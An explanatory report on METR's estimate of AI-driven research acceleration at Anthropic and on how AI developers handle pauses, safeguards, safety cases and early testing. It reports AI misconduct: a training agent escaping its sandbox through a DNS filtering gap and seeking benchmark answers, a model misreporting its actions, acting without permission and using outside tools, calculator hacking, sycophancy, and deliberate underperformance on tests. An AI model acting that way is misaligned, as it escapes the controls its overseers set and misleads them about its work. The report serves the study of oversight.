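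The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index is more relevant to a study of AI research.

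METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before that, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

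The benchmark data alone would therefore be weak evidence that the pace of progress had doubled. METR also drew on interviews and internal evidence that it could not publish. Most of the staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

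METR more confidently ruled out one possible cause, faster growth in training computation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a figure METR called very uncertain. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when progress first sped up. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the most important factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

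So far, AI has mostly contributed by helping people with their research. METR saw some signs that models working on their own would soon contribute more. It found no evidence of a shortage of computation, data or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of these possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

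### The models outsiders could not see

Anthropic had already published an estimated speedup of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these under the codenames METR was given. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

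New models that score above the line fitted to older ones make the line steeper, which raises the estimated pace. The newest models have a particularly large influence because they are at the end of the line. But the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval, and would not have mattered much on its own.

More importantly, the new models helped to distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. The unreleased models made that less plausible because the faster progress continued with them. Anthropic had this evidence months before outsiders could. Model 2 had finished training more than three months before METR published its study, and it was still unreleased at that point.

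METR dated each model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This is more useful here than the release date because employees can use a model to help build its successor as soon as they have access, even if the public never gets it. A chart of released models therefore leaves out the newest capabilities and part of what may be causing the acceleration.

Anthropic supplied the scores for the unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to those models, so it could examine Anthropic's data but not repeat the tests. Outsiders therefore depend on Anthropic's own measurements to judge its pace over the most recent part of the trend.

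### How much faster researchers feel

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is different from the company's.

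Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model is staff work and the other half is waiting for training runs and experiments. If AI speeds up the staff work 12-fold but doesn't shorten the waiting, the whole process takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time, so the company progresses only about 1.8 times as fast. An answer of 12 in the poll is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, even if every employee answered accurately.

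In a wider survey of AI use, published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggested that its staff had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how much AI seemed to help people and how much it actually did.

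Surveys can still be useful if a company repeats the same questions. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each time, the change between two answers is more informative than either answer alone. Respondents in METR's survey put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, but they gave both figures at the same time and had to recall the earlier one. With regular polls, people wouldn't have to recall earlier figures, though enthusiasm for a new model could still inflate the latest result.

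### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and identify the findings that depended on it. As METR acknowledged, readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

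Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a less convincing one for withholding evidence that would help outsiders judge how fast the company is moving. Some information probably would help both competitors and outside judges, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is like this.

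The redactions matter more than usual because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

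Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, writing that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi. McCandlish neither accepted nor rejected that reading in his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to specify. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

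Whether Anthropic has crossed the line depends partly on whether all acceleration counts or only the part that AI causes. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the line of two. Applying the same share to METR's confidence interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4. If only AI's part counts, the evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the line, and Cotra is more confident than the benchmark data justify. Cotra's reading is easier to defend if all acceleration counts.

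The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR says it might be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and gives reasons to think it was. If the true earlier pace was 20% faster than the index indicates, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR may also have given too little weight to factors other than AI.

The estimate may also be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published results showing poor performance on open-ended work, which makes this concern more plausible.

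METR also gives reasons why it might be underestimating the acceleration, according to a German translation of its summary (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, which an average over the whole year would hide. If progress was 1.4 times as fast as before in the first half of the year and 2.4 times as fast in the second, the average would be 1.9. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

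The risk could be low, as METR judged, even if the threshold had been crossed, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Waiting for conclusive evidence would defeat that purpose. Even the view that a crossing was plausible became public only 113 days after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4.

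## How developers decide when the evidence is late or partial

A developer that acts before the evidence is conclusive has to decide how much to trust it. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. A quick test catches 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the test misses 40 of them. The other 900 are safe, and 855 of them pass. A model that passes therefore still has a 40 in 895 chance, or about 4.5%, of being dangerous. A slower test that catches 90% of dangerous models, with the same false alarm rate, would reduce that to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

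The answer also depends on the starting estimate.

| Chance of danger before testing | After a clean quick test | After a clean slower test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |

A clean quick test is fairly reassuring about an ordinary model, but much less so about one that experts already suspect.

Whether to wait for the slower test depends on the cost of waiting and how much harm a dangerous model could do. Suppose 895 models pass the quick test, 40 of them are dangerous, and the slower test would catch 30 of those 40 without adding false alarms. Waiting then prevents a dangerous release in 30 of 895 cases, so on average it is worthwhile if the harm from such a release would be at least about 30 times the cost of waiting. If the delay costs $10 million, the harm would have to be at least about $300 million to justify it. A developer would therefore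 release the model if it feared $50 million of harm, but wait if it feared $10 billion.

The break-even point is higher when harm is reversible. It would rise to about $3 billion if the developer could withdraw the model in time to prevent 90% of the harm, but it stays at $300 million for harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", and evidence from real use comes too late for such risks.

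The developer can also add safeguards and release the model immediately. If the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the risk after a clean quick test is equivalent to a 0.45% chance of the full harm. That is less risk than the slower test would leave without safeguards. This makes safeguards attractive, provided they work that well.

No developer knows what share of dangerous frontier models a test catches, because measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. There is also no agreed monetary value for the harm an epidemic would cause. Ziosi and colleagues list both risk acceptance and deployment decisions among the field's open problems. In practice, developers have added safeguards, held back releases, stopped training or gone ahead, usually based on judgement rather than a written calculation.

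### Adding safeguards before proving the danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stricter than any of its earlier models had needed. They were meant to prevent people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or stealing its weights. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required these protections. It planned to continue testing and said it might remove or adjust them if the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

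According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began work on the protections because it expected models in the near future to need them, although its most recent model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not. The work produced filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, along with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, so that stealing them would take long enough to be noticed.

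Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. The laboratory trial that began the following month included Opus 4 models among others, but it didn't test them separately and was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from using the models. Anthropic's decision still looks sensible, because the filters covered few topics and, by the company's own account, added only moderate computing costs, while the harm they were meant to prevent could have been enormous.

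Anthropic was less cautious about ASL-4, the next level up. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from May 2025, pointed out that Anthropic's latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4, even though the company said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That may excuse Anthropic from the old promise, but without a public definition, outsiders still couldn't check its conclusion about Opus 4.

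OpenAI made similar decisions about biology. It later recalled that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm. The laboratory trial is only indirect evidence about this decision, because its participants used other OpenAI models.

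By the end of 2025, OpenAI had made precaution its normal practice in cybersecurity, announcing that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High, so the preparation was not very premature.

Astra had the clearest outcome of these cases. On 7 August 2026, with only a few days of test results, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model and extended monitoring to every agentic use of it, including training and evaluation. The Critical rating on 1 September supported these precautions. If OpenAI had waited for that rating, staff would have used and trained a Critical model under the old rules for another 25 days.

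A developer that relies on precautionary safeguards has to test them as well as the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. On a set of chemistry questions related to weapons, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability test alone would have made the two models look equally risky. These models are now old, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions as a substitute for testing those versions.

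Bowen and colleagues also warn that if a developer adds good safeguards but never finishes measuring the model's underlying ability, it can't tell how much damage would follow if the safeguards failed. Anthropic's promise to keep testing Opus 4 therefore mattered even if the protections stayed on.

### Holding a release

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae, relaying Bloomberg, reported that rivals were hurrying to release their own models and that Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered rigorous tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

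Those tests suggest the alarm was false, but they don't show that the delay was a mistake. The team's warning was a reason to start from a higher estimate of the danger, and the table above shows that a clean result from a quick test would then have proved little. Amodei called the decision painful, but the delay lasted only about a week. Anthropic would also have been unwise to conclude that its safety team worries too much, since it gave its next major model the stricter protections three months later.

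OpenAI relied on firmer evidence when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that the new model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, that it was more inclined to go ahead without permission, and that it at times tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

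Results from the previous model would have been falsely reassuring. GPT-6 Astra had never gone after the forbidden targets in OpenAI's honeypot tests, and OpenAI had described it as its most aligned model to date, but the next version behaved worse.

No later evidence can show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if customers had used it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely exploited gaps in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the problems were not permanent. OpenAI also lost less by holding the model back than it would have by scrapping it completely, because it hoped to train future models from the same base model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, safety and commercial interest both favored holding the model back, so we can infer little from this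 case about what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved.

### Stopping training after an incident

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI, staff then reviewed each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. The two-week pause in RL training and the longer hold on the largest run were part of the same effort. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, as saying that workloads would wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

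OpenAI's decision to stop was less speculative than the one about Opus 4 because the company already had proof of a serious failure. The later finding that Astra was Critical further supported the decision. It is less clear that OpenAI was ready to resume, because on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run reached the public internet and queried an outside chatbot.

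IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes an agent that was trying to identify a person from biographical clues and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, which failed at first. It guessed that the task came from a known benchmark and looked for the answer in a copy of the benchmark's data. It also found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used that gap to get around the restriction.

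OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It kept the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system further to look for other gaps. It decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

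The second pause was easier to justify than the first, because OpenAI knew which control had failed and could test the repair. In November it went further and said the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. It had also built a central control that can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Both changes suggest that OpenAI decided its earlier precautions were too weak. The first pause hadn't prevented the second incident, perhaps because a company that hardens its systems after an attack tends to focus on the kind of attack it has just seen.

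Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its evaluations with internet access after it discovered its own incidents in July. The incidents had already shown that those evaluations could harm outsiders, so waiting for further proof would have gained little. But in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow development as a whole. Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next frontier model to strengthen its safeguards, so its view seems to have changed.

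### Going ahead on what is known

Developers sometimes proceed despite warnings. Drawing on messages seen by The New York Times, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly set the concerns aside to meet release dates.

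In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. This supported the employees' warning. The warning was also easier to act on than a prediction about what a model might do, because executives could have found out which tests lacked monitoring without first deciding how dangerous the models were.

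Releasing a model with late or partial evidence turned out better for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. METR agreed that Opus 4.6's risk was low, but its agreement depended on evidence that appeared after the release. Releasing the GPT-4o update was a mistake, though OpenAI could quickly undo it.

These outcomes are a poor guide to how often developers should go ahead. A model with a 4.5% chance of being dangerous will usually prove safe, so a developer could release several such models without trouble and come to overrate its tests. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, raised a similar concern when he left the company, in an essay of 3 October 2026 summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He criticised the optimistic assumption that a company can sort out problems as they appear, and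 said the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

### What precaution costs

Precautions have drawbacks even when they are justified. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It said it would not bill customers for the extra computing used for monitoring, but the monitoring leaves less computing for other work.

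False alarms also affect users. If Astra's monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For API customers, Axios noted, the task stops without that option. OpenAI also expected the checks to interrupt some defensive security work. Those interruptions reduce safety, because Astra can find flaws that defenders want to fix before attackers discover them.

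False alarms are likely to be common if dangerous models are rare. In the example at the start of this section, the quick test flags 60 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so 43% of its alarms are false. If only 1% of models were dangerous, almost nine in ten alarms would be false. A company that stopped work for months after every alarm would waste a lot of time, and its staff might start arguing for ignoring the test.

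This is a good reason for the first response to take little time and effort. Anthropic spent less than a week checking the warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI applies the same idea on a much smaller scale in its training clusters, where staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert from the monitoring system is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so uncertainty is a reason to stop until it is resolved.

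Developers can adopt precautionary safeguards more easily if they review them later and remove any that prove unnecessary. Anthropic's willingness to remove the ASL-3 protections made it easier to add them before it was sure the model needed them. Without such a review, unnecessary safeguards could remain for years, and the company would have more reason to resist new ones.

### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

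Companies waiting for evidence also worry about what rivals will do in the meantime. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could consider releasing a model with critical risk if another company had already released a similar one. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk.

In 2023, Anthropic made a firmer promise than most developers, committing to pause training when safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, the world could end up less safe because the less careful companies would set the pace.

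The argument adds the danger from a rival's model to the downsides of waiting in the calculation above. It is strongest when the rival is close behind, takes fewer precautions and will not respond to a pause. It is weaker as a reason to skip a short delay. OpenAI halted RL training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released a leading model on 3 September. The argument might be stronger against a six-month pause, but none of the 2026 cases tested one.

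The argument also creates a problem if every company accepts it, because each can say it is willing to wait if the others do, and none of them waits. thezvi argued the reverse after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that Anthropic already had an edge with Claude Opus 5.5 and so could hold back its own next large models for a while.

The pledge was useful because it settled part of the decision before the company knew what it would lose by delaying. Without a pledge, executives have to weigh incomplete evidence against a funding round or a launch date just when those are most pressing. However, a fixed rule can stop training because of a flawed test, and Anthropic had learned by 2024 that it could not predict precisely when a model would become dangerous. A company can also abandon a voluntary pledge when it becomes inconvenient. The pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes stop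 without having promised to, but OpenAI's followed embarrassing incidents that made continuing hard to defend, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a worrying test result alone.

An agreement between companies would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because rivals would have to wait too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post from around 1 December, reports that OpenAI called for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it, so it doesn't yet bind anyone.

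### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea earlier in its own process, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

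Requiring a safety case would mainly change what happens when evidence is late. Under an ordinary process, training continues until somebody finds a reason to stop it. With the requirement, the developer can't proceed until it can give good reasons for thinking the run is safe. A slow evaluation then delays training instead of leaving people exposed to an untested model.

The argument must cover three kinds of protection: training that discourages bad behaviour, barriers that contain the model, and monitoring that catches what gets through. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further training. The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment.

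*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's process for reviewing the safety case for a training run. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new flaw might invalidate the case, the company has to start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

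The veto and the dissenting report are the most promising parts of these guidelines. The employees who warned about monitoring before July had to persuade executives to act. Under the guidelines, the training team would have to answer a written objection before it could proceed. But the reviewers still work for the company and share its interest in finishing the run.

The main weakness of safety cases, which the September incident had already exposed, is that they can depend on untested assumptions. OpenAI had a safety case for the run in which the agent got out. It "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Because these assumptions were in writing, it was easy to see what had failed and why other runs might be unsafe too. But the reviewers had accepted a false assumption, and OpenAI found out because a model violated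 it. A safety case can keep a developer from going ahead without an argument, but the assumptions behind that argument still need to be tested.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Unlike a certified aircraft, a model in an RL run is meant to change, so someone would have to update its safety case repeatedly during the run.

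Outsiders are starting to check some of the assumptions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine claims such as that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Four months is several times longer than the gap between the release of GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of its successor, so Apollo's findings about particular models may well be out of date when it publishes them. Its findings about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models should stay relevant for longer.

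## Getting usable results sooner

A developer that wants evidence earlier can start testing before training ends, save its slow tests for the models that seem to need them, or forecast results it can't yet measure. It can also let outsiders examine its work throughout the year instead of only in the last weeks before a release. Each method produces results sooner but makes them somewhat less valid.

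### Testing during training

A developer can test during training by saving a checkpoint, fine-tuning it briefly so that it can follow instructions and use tools, and testing that copy while training continues. Suppose a run takes 90 days and the slow tests take 14. If the developer waits for the finished model, it has its results on day 104. If it tests a checkpoint from day 76, the results arrive as training ends, and it can decide on day 93 after a three-day check of the finished model. That saves 11 days, but the thorough tests are run on a model with two weeks less training, and only the short check covers the effects of those last two weeks.

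Testing several checkpoints also shows how quickly an ability is growing. A score of 40% is more worrying if the two previous checkpoints scored 10% and 20% than if they scored 38% and 39%. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, so the earliest scores are the least reliable.

How early developers need to start testing depends on the danger. The Forum reasons that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a significant concern only once a model is widely available, so developers can test for it close to release. They have to test sooner for abilities that are dangerous inside the company, such as acting autonomously, deceiving testers, or helping a sophisticated attacker who steals the weights during training.

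Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outside testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, although it has an interest in the argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. But an earlier checkpoint would have helped only if somebody had run tests like the honeypot tests on it, and OpenAI built those after the incident. Early tests also need strict containment, as the July escape showed.

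### Cheap tests first

Developers can save time by running quick tests on every model and slow ones only where the quick results cause concern. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer already considers safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower, testing can stop. Otherwise, a bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a specific skill that experts think an attacker lacks, such as laboratory technique. If it can, a threat simulation covers much of the attack, for example in a trial with novices like Hong and colleagues'.

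OpenAI's assessment of Astra under its Preparedness Framework followed a similar sequence, from an automated benchmark to expert tests.

The saving depends on how many models the screening test sends to the experts. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and the expert test catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines.

| Which models the experts test | Number tested | Dangerous models caught |
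|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 9 |
| Those above a high trigger score (80% of dangerous models, 10% of safe ones) | 17 | 7.2 |
| Those above a low trigger score (95% of dangerous models, 40% of safe ones) | 45.5 | 8.6 |

With the high trigger score, the experts do about a sixth of the work, but 2.8 dangerous models get through instead of one. The low trigger score prevents most of those extra misses and still halves the experts' work. Because a missed danger usually does more harm than an unnecessary test, developers should normally set the trigger low.

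A quick general test can also miss a new model's improvement in one risky field if the model performs much like its predecessor overall. Some developers skip these assessments for models trained with less than a set amount of computation, but the Forum makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. It also suggests more thorough testing when a score is unexpectedly low, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

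### Validating a leading indicator

Cheap tests are most useful if their results change before a dangerous ability appears. The Forum's examples of such leading indicators include benchmark scores and perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), which measures how well a model predicts text. Some developers have begun building dashboards to track such indicators in real time. thezvi reports that OpenAI released data in November on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, which could help outsiders track that indicator. But the Forum acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could reliably predict how a given benchmark gain would translate into real-world ability.

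A developer could validate an indicator much as doctors validate a screening test. It would first write down what it will measure, what level counts as a warning, and which slow test will show whether the warning was right. It would then record the indicator at each checkpoint of several models and run the slow test on every one of those checkpoints, because testing only after a warning would not reveal the dangers that the indicator missed. Finally, it would count the missed dangers and false alarms, and measure how early the correct warnings came.

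The warning also has to come early enough to act on. If the slow test takes 14 days and new safeguards take another 45, an indicator that changes only 30 days before the threshold is reached comes too late, even if it is accurate.

The main difficulty is the shortage of cases. An indicator that gave a warning before five out of five threshold crossings could still have a success rate of only 55%, because an indicator with that rate has a 5% chance of getting all five right. A developer may see its frontier models cross a given threshold only once. It can get more cases by studying harmless abilities, but then it has to assume that the indicator works equally well for dangerous ones. It would also need to repeat the validation after a major change in training, such as a much longer RL run.

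### Replaying past conversations

A developer can have an unreleased model replay past conversations, as OpenAI does, to estimate failure rates that it could otherwise measure only after release. The developer needs the conversations and another model to grade the answers. OpenAI says the method requires a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which it can reuse conversations and graders. Its announcement doesn't say how long a replay takes.

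Replay can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 introduced a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before release. They knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period they studied, so the audit was tested on only one such fault, and that fault was fairly common. Replay might also have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if the grader had treated flattery as a fault.

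The paper is more cautious than OpenAI's announcement about the forecasts' accuracy. It compares the forecasts with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the preregistered statistical test.

Replay was more useful for behaviours that had changed. It gave the better estimate for eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine more stable categories. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, so it makes sense to run the replay anyway and to distrust small predicted differences.

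Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the real product perfectly. They think the mismatch arose mainly because they generated answers with different software from the product's, and say they have since fixed this.

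Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real results, but they had changed their method after the model came out, so the test was not quite a pre-release forecast. They also left out business and API customers and conversations with attached files, so the estimates may not apply to those uses.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with coding agents. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of each task from the simulated one. At first, the judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing,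 once the simulator could consult the original record, the code as it had been at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, the misalignment rates were close to the real ones. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, a kind of warning a developer needs before giving a model to its staff.

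Outsiders can replay public conversations as soon as they have access to a model, although they usually can't see its private reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew more where the grader had to judge what the model was thinking, roughly tripling for concealed uncertainty.

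### Forecasting from release dates

Trends can provide estimates before there is any model to test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a study from Apollo Research and the MATS research programme, predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line between the release dates of the best models and their Elo ratings, which come from a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between Elo ratings and benchmark scores:

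z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f).

Here x is the release date, z the Elo rating and y the benchmark score. The data determine the constants c, d, e and f (e is not the base of natural logarithms), and σ is the S-shaped function that Zhang and colleagues also used. Suppose the best model today scores 50%, and each Elo point adds 0.01 to the quantity inside σ. If the best rating rises by 100 points over the next year, the forecast score is 73%. If it rises by 150 points, the forecast score is 82%, so an error in forecasting the rating carries over into the forecast score.

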